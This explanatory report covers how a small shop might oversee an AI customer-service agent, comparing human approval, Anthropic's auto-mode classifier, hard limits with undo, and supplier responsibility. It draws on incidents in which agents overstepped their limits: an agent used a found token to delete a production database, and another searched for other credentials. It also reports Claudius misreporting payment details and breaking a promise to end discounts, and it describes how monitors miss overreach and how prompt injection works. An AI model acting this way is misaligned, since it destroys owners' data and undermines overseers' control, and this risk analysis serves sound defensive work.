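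A 40-euro refund for a lamp that the customer never sent back would still go through, because it is small, within the window and doesn't look unusual. The daily report exists for such cases. The office manager can pick a few refunds from it and look for the items in the returns bin. This won't recover the money, but it may reveal a pattern early.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the office manager's phone shows this message: "Customer reports damaged item. Approve refund?" The only sensible responses are to trust the agent or to look everything up, and on a busy day most people will trust the agent. A useful request contains enough to make a decision possible:

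- **The action:** refund 129 euros to the card used for the purchase.
- **The target:** one order for a floor lamp, delivered 41 days ago, in the live payment account.
- **The evidence:** the customer's email and photograph, the return record (none) and earlier refunds on the order (none).
- **How to undo it:** the shop would have to ask the customer to send the money back.

The request should also show which rules stopped the action. In this case, the refund is above 100 euros and the window closed 11 days ago. The office manager can then see that the decision is whether to make an exception for a customer who reported the damage late.

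An approval request should describe the target of the action with particular care. If the PocketOS agent had asked permission to "delete a volume to fix a staging problem", a reviewer might well have agreed. A request that named the volume and showed that it held the production database would probably have got a different answer.

For the same reason, the software should copy the target and the evidence directly from the connected systems. Agents sometimes make up the result of a lookup they never did, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary cannot tell.

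### An escalation path for the shop

The shop's written rule has to cover what happens when the agent reaches an approval gate and when someone suspects that the agent itself is going wrong.

| | The agent needs an answer | Someone suspects a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Any action that waits for approval; a system rejects the agent's credential; the same step fails twice; a customer mentions an injury or a lawyer | Refunds nobody asked for; two customers reporting the same wrong answer in a day; a payment log that doesn't match the agent's list |
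| Immediate step | The software holds the action and sends the customer a fixed message promising a reply from a person | Whoever notices switches off the agent's access to payments and email, without asking permission |
| First contact | Office manager | Founder, by phone |
| Deputy | Founder | Office manager |
| Time limit | Two working hours, then the deputy; two more, then the request lapses | 15 minutes, then the deputy |
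| If nobody answers | The agent does nothing, and the case goes on the next working morning's list | The agent stays off |
| Who decides | The office manager or the founder approves or refuses, with a one-line reason | Only the founder, or the office manager if the founder is away, may restart the agent, after reading the log and finding the cause |

If the founder and the office manager are both away, the agent only drafts replies until one of them is back.

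The trigger for a rejected credential is meant to prevent a repeat of the PocketOS incident. The rule that anyone may stop the agent is meant for the packer who notices strange refunds on a Saturday. It works only if the packer has a credential that can switch the agent off. Ideally, that credential would do nothing else, so the founder could give it to all eight people without worrying.

The rule that no answer means no action matters most when everyone is at home. If nothing stopped it, the runaway agent that refunds ten old orders an hour would cost the shop 25,200 euros over a 63-hour weekend. Suppose it has already paid out the usual 1,200 euros by six on Friday evening. It can pay another 300 before it reaches the daily limit of 1,500, then 1,500 on each of Saturday and Sunday, and 1,500 more before nine on Monday. The total is at most 4,800 euros, even if nobody looks at a phone all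 weekend.

Waiting for approval can also cause problems. A customer with a genuine claim for 129 euros may hear nothing useful until Monday. If a customer asks on Saturday to cancel an order that is due to leave the warehouse early on Monday, it may ship before anyone approves the cancellation. The shop can prevent this by letting the agent put the order on hold without approval, because anyone can release a hold later.

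### What governments advise

In *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre also advises businesses to decide who is accountable, as the first of six practices. An organisation should start by making a senior leader responsible for all its use of AI. The "next steps" include making a specific person accountable for each AI system, training those people, and clarifying what each supplier is responsible for.

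The Centre also recommends matching oversight to the stakes. Automated monitoring may be enough for low-stakes uses, while high-stakes decisions may need mandatory human review. Its list of the first things to set up includes points where people can pause, override, roll back or shut down a system.

This edition is written for organisations in the early stages of adopting AI and has no separate list for small firms. It has 13 actions for getting started and 17 next steps, and it advises documenting each one. The Centre says the practices will be simple for anyone starting small and that nobody has to do everything at once. Even so, carrying out and documenting 13 actions is a lot of work for eight people who bought an agent to save time. Naming the accountable people is easy, since the founder is both the senior leader and the obvious owner of the only agent.

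Singapore's framework for AI agents, introduced in January 2026, treats human approval as one safeguard among several. One of its four parts aims to make people "meaningfully accountable", partly by defining significant checkpoints that require human approval, according to MDDI's government announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The other parts cover limits on what agents can do, technical controls, and training and transparency for users.

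The legal news site Mondaq adds that the framework recommends dividing responsibilities among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and using contracts to specify what outside companies must do. The shop has no product or cybersecurity team, so its founder would have to cover all three roles or rely on the supplier's contract for part of the work. A shop that size has little power to negotiate that contract.

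### Habit and headcount

The most common objection is that approval becomes a habit. After 50 sensible requests, people approve the next one without reading it. Fintech News Singapore reports that Singapore's regulator warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable in the past. An agent that is right 99% of the time may therefore be harder to supervise than one that often makes obvious mistakes.

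Small firms have few people to review agents' work. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) estimates that one person can read the output of five agents but can only sample the output of 30. Reviewing also competes with other work. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment led by Boston University in which 98% of managers in the control group asked for an extra review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost.

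Supporters of approval reply that a firm should ask for few approvals and make each one informative. Collard, who wants every agent to have a designated owner, says that this can't mean hovering over its shoulder. A rough test is to compare the loss that a review prevents with the time it takes. A review is worth doing when

**share of requests that are wrong × chance the reviewer notices × loss if it goes through > cost of the review**

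Suppose a review costs 1 euro, for two minutes of an employee's time at 30 euros an hour, and the reviewer notices 70% of errors. If 5% of the large refunds are wrong and they average 130 euros, each review saves about 4.55 euros. If 1% of the ordinary 40-euro refunds are wrong, each review saves only 0.28 euros, which is less than it costs. Requiring approval for every refund would also send the office manager 30 requests a day, most of them dull, and that is likely to reduce the share of errors noticed.

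The test depends on an error rate that the shop doesn't know at first. Reviewing ordinary refunds would be worthwhile if more than about 3.6% of them were wrong. The office manager can estimate this rate from spot checks, so the founder can start with strict gates and relax them where the checks keep finding no errors. If the record of approvals shows that the office manager has approved the last 200 requests of one kind, the founder should find out whether all 200 were sound or whether the office manager has stopped reading them. Rechecking 20 of the orders would usually be enough to tell.

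## The view that software should do the routine checking

Supporters of automated checking want software to examine every action, so that people see only the few cases it can't settle. Software, unlike a tired office manager, applies the same check to the two-hundredth request as to the first, and it also works on Saturday nights.

The case for automated checks is strongest in a small firm, where the realistic alternative is often no check at all. In the invented shop, having an employee review every ordinary refund costs more than it saves. An automated check might cost 2 cents per refund, plus 0.4 cents of the office manager's time for false alarms. If 1% of the ordinary 40-euro refunds are wrong, the check pays for itself once it catches more than 6% of those errors.

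Much of this checking doesn't need a language model, because a fixed rule such as the 30-day limit gives the same result every time. A classifier is more useful for actions that nobody could list in advance, such as an email that promises a customer something the shop doesn't offer.

### How Claude Code checks an action

Anthropic has published a detailed account of one such classifier. The company's programming agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the user before each change or command, and users said yes 93% of the time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published on 25 March 2026, explains a setting that replaces most of these requests with an automated decision. An action passes through up to three steps:

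1. The software always allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text. Users can add their own permitted actions, but auto mode ignores any permission broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder. Programmers keep such files under version control, which records every change, so they can review an edit later and reverse it.
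3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands to the operating system, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier is itself a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version). It first gives a yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and skip the slower second stage, in which the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

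The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the firm or switching off logging. A firm can edit this list and name the systems it trusts. The classifier must also judge whether the user authorised the action, and treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one example, adapted from Anthropic's record of its own incidents, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

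In another example, similar to what happened at PocketOS, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode would block that search because the tokens might be meant for a different task. Auto mode is designed to prevent this kind of mistake, but the PocketOS case doesn't test it because PocketOS was using Cursor, not Claude Code.

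The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent can generate a persuasive reason for almost anything, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and it didn't want the classifier to accept such claims. When Anthropic put the explanations and results back in, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. When the classifier received only the actions, it let fewer dangerous ones through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

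The drawback is that if an agent asks to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

### What happens after a block

The task continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the decision, so a false alarm usually leads to just one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can't change these thresholds, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action.

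Going back to the user only works if someone is there. In the March design, an unattended run ended when it reached either threshold. According to the current documentation, the agent instead skips the blocked action and carries on with the rest of the task. A firm that leaves an agent working overnight would need its own alarm for repeated blocks, or nobody may know about them until morning.

### The March 2026 evaluation

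Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday use of Claude Code, and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. Those 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | False alarm rate (10,000 actions) | Miss rate (52 overreaching actions) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

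The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. A hypothetical example shows why Anthropic accepted this tradeoff. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would catch about nine of them and raise some 850 false alarms, so only about one block in 92 would be justified. With both stages, the classifier would catch about eight and raise 40 false alarms. One block in six would then be justified, and a person might still read the list of blocked actions.

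The false alarm rate is fairly precise for Anthropic's own staff, since 0.4% of 10,000 actions is 40. The miss rate is much less certain because it is based on only 9 misses out of 52 dangerous actions. If those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test is good evidence that the classifier misses more than one dangerous action in a hundred, but it can't show whether the rate is closer to one in ten or one in four.

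The sample wasn't random either, because it contains only overreach that somebody noticed. Overreach that people missed may be harder for a classifier to spot too. Anthropic also says it used a set of real overreaching actions to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier would see. If that was the same set, the result may make the classifier look somewhat better than it is.

### Why most misses were about consent

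In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes waiting for approval), and the agent then does a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the next one.

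Danger is often visible in the action, because a command that deletes a database looks much the same in every session, but consent depends on what the person knew and meant when they typed a short instruction. Someone who asks for a clean-up may not know that overwriting history is one way to do it. Reading users' words more strictly would catch more of these cases but also block actions that people wanted. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version that helped more than it hurt.

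The current documentation puts more of the burden on the user. To clear a block, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the particular branch (line of work) that a force-push would overwrite. Typing "you can force-push" isn't enough. Each approval covers only one action unless the user says it is a standing one.

The same problem could easily arise in the shop. Suppose the customer-service colleague writes "clear the backlog of complaints" and the agent starts refunding last year's orders. A classifier might well detect the unusual number of refunds and still classify the message as permission for them.

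### From code to refunds

Results from programming may not carry over to a shop. Reid and colleagues describe software as "somewhat the exception rather than the rule" for agents, because programs can check the output and errors show up quickly. Auto mode benefits from this when it lets the agent edit project files unchecked. The shop has no equivalent of version control for the emails it sends or the refunds it pays.

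A classifier like Anthropic's also compares actions with what the user asked for, so it can't detect when the user asked for the wrong thing. It would allow the late refunds caused by the colleague typing 60 days by mistake, and only the fixed 30-day rule would stop them.

Auto mode's classifier would also miss a refund for a lamp that the customer never sent back, because it doesn't receive the return record. It is deliberately given less information than the agent, which helps it judge whether the agent has exceeded its authority, but catching a factual mistake requires a separate check that takes the return record directly from the shop's system. In the Villanova study of failed runs, the best-scoring control was an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents had ignored.

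Anthropic's documentation advises adding a fixed rule that always denies any action that must never happen. A user can also tell the agent "don't push", and the classifier will enforce it, but the software may drop that message when it condenses a long conversation.

Before relying on a classifier, the shop could run it on past refunds that the office manager has already checked. It would need many examples, because even if the classifier caught all of 20 refunds known to be wrong, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

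### When the checker makes the same mistake

The risk that similar models fail on the same inputs applies to an agent and its checker too. In March, auto mode used Sonnet 4.6 to check agents that could also be running on Sonnet 4.6.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. In a larger dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

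Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after the researchers allowed for other factors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another supplier therefore probably helps a little but doesn't provide an independent second opinion.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's answers as the correct ones. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from their own company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. A strong model used to check a cheaper one could therefore overrate it.

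Suppose the shop pays 900 refunds in a month and 9 of them are wrong. If a checker missed 17% of errors, independently of the agent, one or two wrong refunds would get through. If it made the same mistake as the agent on half of them and missed 17% of the rest, about five would get through.

The findings of Kim and colleagues come from exam questions. They apply more directly when someone asks a second chatbot whether the first one's answer is right than they do to auto mode, where the agent works out how to finish the job and the classifier judges whether the user authorised a particular step. The classifier also doesn't see the agent's explanation, so mistakes in it can't affect the classifier's judgment.

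ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey by the research company GWI in which 36% of UK business leaders said they cross-check AI output with a different AI tool. Only 29% verify output "most of the time", and 31% do so occasionally. 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. These figures are only a rough guide, because ITPro doesn't give the sample size and GWI sells the kind of data it says firms should check AI output against.

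Checking is inconsistent in bigger firms too. *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 75 senior marketing leaders at organisations with revenue above 30 million pounds. Only 27% always review AI output before using it, and 12% rarely or almost never do.

Asking a second chatbot to check the first one's work is much weaker than an automatic check that can block an action. It happens only when someone remembers, and the second chatbot can't stop a payment. Agreement between two chatbots is also weak evidence about private facts such as a shop's returns policy.

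### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic has tried having one agent supervise another in a real shop. In 2025, the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees. In the first phase it worked alone and lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold goods for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and for a time told them to pay into an account that didn't exist. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claudius said it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

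In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the researchers added a second agent as chief executive to set sales targets and decide on requests for leniency towards customers. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which reduced revenue just as discounts had.

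The business started to make money, though Anthropic suspects this was despite the manager. The researchers had also introduced newer models and better tools, so nobody can say how much of the fall in discounts was due to supervision. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. In one case, both were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. A staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

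Set procedures worked better. The researchers made Claudius look up a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer, and ensured it could always see what the shop had paid for its stock. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Another agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, also did fairly well, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because the jobs were clearly separated.

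The customers were unusually difficult, since many of them enjoyed testing the agents. The manager also had a much broader role than a classifier, because it had to meet sales targets as well as judge requests. The results are therefore poor evidence against narrow automated checks, but they do count against simply putting a second general-purpose agent in charge of the first. The tripled refunds are a particular warning for a shop whose agent pays refunds.

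### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as an opt-in research preview. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. An update on 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans from the following week. By early November, auto mode was also the default for Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan, except in organisations with the settings for US health-privacy law, where sessions still start with manual approval. On 4 November, Anthropic made a similar check the default in a command for setting up new agents on its Managed Agents service.

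Unattended runs are another exception. By default, they now start in manual mode, where the software refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has permitted it in advance.

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, objects that a default affects people who never made a choice, even though he had switched his own work to auto mode in June. He knew then what the feature did and accepted the blame if it went wrong. A founder who starts using Claude Code today may not know that the classifier exists, let alone that it missed 17% of overreaching actions in Anthropic's test.

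Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these results. It designed the classifier, built the test from its own employees' sessions and sells the product. Fewer interruptions make the product more attractive, and Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. Later comparisons with human approval favour auto mode, both in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and in real sessions, but Anthropic ran or paid for those too.

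To its credit, the company published an unflattering miss rate and called it "the honest number". It also says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews each action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Who answers for a missed error

Neither a classifier nor the agent can be held responsible for a bad refund. ITPro reports that 34% of the leaders GWI surveyed said responsibility is shared when a decision informed by AI goes wrong, while 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output. None of these answers identifies the person who decided to trust an automated check.

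If accountability follows the process, the founder is accountable for the agent's errors in the shop. Before relying on a classifier, the founder should decide which actions it covers and who reads the list of actions it blocked. That list doesn't include errors the classifier missed, so the office manager still has to check a sample of the refunds it allowed.

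## The view that limits and undo matter more than review

Spot checks find only some of the errors that a classifier lets through. Supporters of limits and undo argue that if every reviewer, human or software, misses some errors, the firm should make sure that those errors are small and that someone can reverse them.

The case for limits over review is strongest for rare, expensive errors. Suppose a check would stop the shop's runaway agent nine times out of ten. The tenth time, the agent would refund old orders all weekend and cost the shop 25,200 euros, so the average loss would be 2,520 euros per incident. A rule that cut the agent off after 2,000 euros would keep the loss below that average even if nobody noticed the error, and the founder would know the worst outcome in advance. With both the check and the rule, the average loss would be 200 euros.

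Official guidance partly supports this view. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). It also calls human oversight essential, so it doesn't support dropping review.

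### Why an instruction is not a limit

An agent's instructions are text that the model reads along with everything else, including customers' emails and the results of lookups. The instructions make the agent less likely to request some refunds, but the payment system still accepts any refund the agent's key permits. A rule inside the payment system applies to every request the agent makes, including those nobody thought to forbid.

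A model may also follow commands that conflict with its instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides such commands in an email or web page. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, calls language models "inherently confusable". It advises designers to rely more on fixed safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do.

A warning or confirmation message doesn't limit an agent that can answer it. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, points out that database tools' error messages often include the option that overrides them, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it. Madden works for Prisma, which makes such tools and has removed the command for wiping a database from its latest version. He concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database password from connecting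 directly.

The rule therefore has to be in the system that carries out the action. At Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, *Restricted Session Scope for agents* (2026) describes a limit on permissions that applies only while an agent is acting for a user. Administrators set the limit, and it can never give the agent more access than the user has.

### What Railway had and what it changed

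Railway already had several protections when the PocketOS agent deleted the production volume, but the agent's request bypassed them. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers could delete a volume in the dashboard, a website designed for people, or through the programming interface, which accepts commands from other software. Dashboard deletions took effect after 48 hours, and customers could undo them until then. The agent used the programming interface, where deletions were immediate.

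Railway's staff knew about the difference before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, a customer asked for help in the thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) after deleting the wrong production volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The customer wrote "I deleted the wrong one" and mentioned no agent, so the missing delay was probably a danger to people as well as agents.

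Railway had four levels of access for software:

- An account token reaches everything the customer can reach.
- A workspace token reaches one workspace, the area a team shares.
- A project token reaches one environment in one project, such as staging.
- OAuth, a login screen for outside apps, lets the customer choose which workspaces or projects an app may reach.

Crane's token was at the account level. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane complained that Railway's tokens didn't restrict operations, which is consistent with Railway's list, since the three token levels limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A project token for staging would have kept the agent out of production. But Crane had created his token to manage web domains, which may have required access to production, and even a narrower production token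 might have permitted the deletion.

Some backups survived because Railway keeps extra copies at another site in case a data centre fails. Crane could neither see nor control these copies, but they made the recovery possible. The deletion command had also affected the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

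| Problem in April | Railway's response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion through the programming interface was immediate | It now takes effect after 48 hours | The data is at risk if nobody notices in time |
| Backups seemed to disappear with the volume | Railway now delays their deletion too | Customers still need a copy elsewhere |
| Customers could easily create too broad a token | Railway promised to review how it presents the choice | Its tokens still have no read-only option |
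| The agent found a long-lived token in a file | Railway steers agents towards a browser login with short-lived tokens | Software can still use an ordinary token |

Railway announced the first fix on 1 May, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). The source for the missing read-only option is a later forum thread, dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The accepted answer suggests using Railway's connection for agents and giving the agent written instructions to ask before doing anything destructive. OAuth has a "viewer" level, according to Railway's authentication guide, but that doesn't help someone who gives an agent an ordinary token.

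### A course platform run by one person

Alexey Grigorev alone runs the technology behind DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers free courses. Late on 26 February 2026, he lost the community's production database while using Claude Code to set up another website. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and records what it manages in a "state file". To save 5 to 10 dollars a month, he added the new site to the setup that already ran the course platform, although Claude Code advised keeping the two apart. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform on his new laptop began building everything again. He stopped it and asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.

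Grigorev then copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it without his noticing. Terraform's list now described the real course platform. When the agent proposed deleting everything on the list with a single command, he thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command destroyed the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

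Amazon's cloud service, AWS, still had a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours later. He had moved to a plan with fast support, which added about 10% to his bill.

In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had explicitly told the agent not to touch production and was watching when it proposed the destructive command. The case supports limits because both an instruction and a person's judgment failed, while deletion protection would have been another obstacle to losing the database. But Grigorev chose review as well as limits. He added deletion protection and independent backups, and in his first account he also said he would check every Terraform plan and run the commands himself. He told Nolan (2026), for *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that AI assistants still save a lot of time.

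### What each limit stops

A narrow credential keeps the agent out of systems that its task doesn't require. The shop's agent has to read and refund orders, so its key shouldn't be able to change prices. But a key that allows correct refunds also allows wrong ones. A short lifetime reduces the danger from a forgotten or stolen key. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, but that is long enough for a nine-second deletion, and some apps can renew their access automatically.

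Separating staging from production lets an agent make mistakes on a copy. The separation fails if anything in staging gives access to production, as Crane's token did. Grigorev had separate test and live databases, but the same state file covered both. For the shop, the nearest equivalent is a test mode in the payment system, where no money moves. Invented orders won't include every odd request from real customers, so some errors will appear only after the agent goes live.

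Caps limit how much damage a repeated error can do. The shop needs caps on both the amount of money and the number of actions, because a limit on refunds won't stop thousands of false emails. Caps don't stop a single destructive action. Railway's *Public API* lists a limit of 10,000 requests an hour for customers on its Pro plan, but deleting a volume takes only one request. Caps also miss slow errors, such as three wrong refunds a day.

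A delay before sending gives someone a chance to cancel. If an agent writes 50 false emails a minute and an employee notices after ten minutes, a 15-minute hold means none of the 500 has been sent. The hold has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the error and reach someone who can clear the queue. On a Saturday night 15 minutes probably won't be enough, but a two-day hold would make the agent useless for answering customers.

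Staged changes sit in a list until someone applies them. Railway's dashboard shows such a list before a customer deploys anything, and the shop could handle price changes the same way. This is still review, since somebody has to read the list, but the reader sees the whole effect at once. Staging protects the shop only if the agent's credential can't apply the changes, because otherwise the agent might approve its own work.

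Soft delete makes it possible to recover data when nobody read the list properly, but the recovery window may be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes at six on Sunday, 15 hours before the shop opens. Railway emails a restoration link when someone deletes a volume, according to a support reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), so recovery may depend on whether anyone reads the founder's email over the weekend.

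The delay also covers only certain kinds of deletion. In *Volume data loss*, a Railway customer who had never set up backups found the tables of a live app empty, although the volume itself was intact. Soft delete can cause problems too. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another customer couldn't reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit.

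A separate backup is the last resort, and it must be stored where the agent's credential can't reach it. Grigorev now exports a copy each night to storage that is independent of both the database and Terraform. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that only exported copies survive the deletion of a volume or project. Its example stores them in Railway's own storage, where an account token might reach both the database and the copies, so another company's storage would be safer. Restoring from even a good nightly backup can lose up to a day's orders, and it can't bring back money or unsend an email.

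### A 2,000-euro cap at the weekend

The approval design made refunds wait for a person's approval once the day's total reached 1,500 euros. A cap that stops the agent must be higher, so suppose the payment system limits refunds to 2,000 euros a day. The runaway agent pays out 400 euros an hour from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning.

| Rule in the payment system | Largest loss over the weekend |
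|---|---|
| No cap | 25,200 euros |
| 2,000 euros a day, resetting at midnight | 8,000 euros |
| 2,000 euros, after which the agent stays off until a person restarts it | 2,000 euros |

The agent would reach the daily cap of 2,000 euros after five hours, at 11 on Friday night. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent would use up Saturday's allowance by five in the morning, then do the same on Sunday and Monday. The weekend's 63 hours fall across four calendar days, so the agent could refund 4 × 2,000 = 8,000 euros. If the cap applied to any 24-hour period instead, the total would be 6,000 euros.

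The table assumes that the shop paid no refunds before six on Friday. If it has already paid its usual 1,200 euros, only 800 remain under the cap, and the largest losses fall to 6,800 euros with a daily reset and 800 euros with a halt. If someone restarts the agent after a halt without finding the cause, the agent can lose another 2,000 euros.

Stopping the agent also stops genuine refunds. The cap allows 50 refunds a day at 40 euros each, and the shop normally pays 30. If requests arrive independently of one another at that rate, they would exceed 50 in a day about once in nine years. After Christmas, however, the average might rise to 45 a day, and requests would then exceed the cap about one day in five.

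A faulty batch of lamps would be worse. If 80 customers asked for refunds on one Saturday, the shop would owe 3,200 euros but pay only 2,000 that day. If the limit reset daily, the other 30 customers would wait until Sunday. If reaching the limit halted the agent, they and everyone who wrote in on Sunday would wait until someone restarted it, perhaps on Monday. Even with a daily reset, a runaway agent can delay genuine claims by using up the day's allowance early in the morning.

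The founder can raise the cap before a busy period, but that also raises the possible loss. With a cap of 3,000 euros and a daily reset, the runaway agent would cost the shop 11,400 euros over the weekend: 2,400 on Friday evening and 3,000 on each of the next three days. With a halt, it would cost 3,000, provided the count doesn't reset at midnight. A halt is probably better for this shop if someone can check the log once a day at weekends. The agent can still answer emails and collect refund requests while payments are off.

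### Who can set the limits up

Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he still didn't know that deleting his database would delete its automatic backups. A shop founder who bought a ready-made agent is less likely to find such a gap. Supporters of limits can reply that setting them up is mostly one-time work, while review takes time every day. The founder can also test a limit, for example by using the agent's key to request a refund just above it. If the payment system has no daily cap, a separate refund balance that only the founder can top up may work instead, provided it can't go overdrawn or refill automatically.

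The easiest access setting is often the broadest, and people in a hurry will tend to keep whichever setting stops the error messages. Railway recommends the account token for personal scripts and for work on a developer's own computer, which is where many coding agents run. When a customer asked in *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config* why an AI agent's commands kept failing, an automated reply said that two basic commands needed an account or workspace token. Another customer, in jjao's *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, fixed a similar problem by switching from a workspace token to an account token, and hadn't known there was a difference.

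Some protections are also aimed at bigger customers. Railway's *Changelog #0284* (2026) introduced "Guardrails", a set of policies for enterprise teams, in early April. The two policies that Abdelwahab lists restrict public web addresses and network connections, so neither would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Grigorev decided against separate AWS accounts for testing and production because he thought the extra work was too much for one person. The 48-hour delay, by contrast, applies to every customer's volumes, and nobody had to configure it.

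### Actions nobody can take back

Undo works best for data in the firm's own systems. The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but the customer may refuse. It can apologise for a false email, but it can't make the recipient forget what the email said. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, a correction won't make the address private again.

Limiting how many actions an agent can take only partly protects against disclosures, since a single disclosure can do the harm. Limiting more tightly what it can read would help more. An agent that can open only the order it is working on can't send out the whole customer list, though it can still send that one order to the wrong person.

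Actions like these need review as well as limits. The Australian guidance calls for human approval when errors would be serious and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, gives deleting critical records and sending data out of a network as examples. In the shop, the office manager would also have to approve emails with customer files, while ordinary refunds under the cap would still go through without approval.

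## The view that suppliers should carry more of the responsibility

Many limits exist only if a supplier builds them. The shop can't add a waiting period to another company's payment system, and PocketOS couldn't add one to Railway's programming interface. Supporters of supplier responsibility argue that the companies behind agents and platforms should prevent more errors and pay for more of the losses.

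### The founder's case against his suppliers

Crane blames Cursor and Railway for the loss of PocketOS's data. He had paid for what he considered the best model available and had written safety rules into the project. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying production systems. Railway did not warn during token creation that the token could delete volumes, and Crane says he would never have stored it if he had known. Railway had also promoted its connection for AI agents the day before the deletion.

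Most of the changes he asks for are ones only a supplier can make. He wants destructive operations to need a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. He also wants hosting companies to publish how quickly they will recover lost data.

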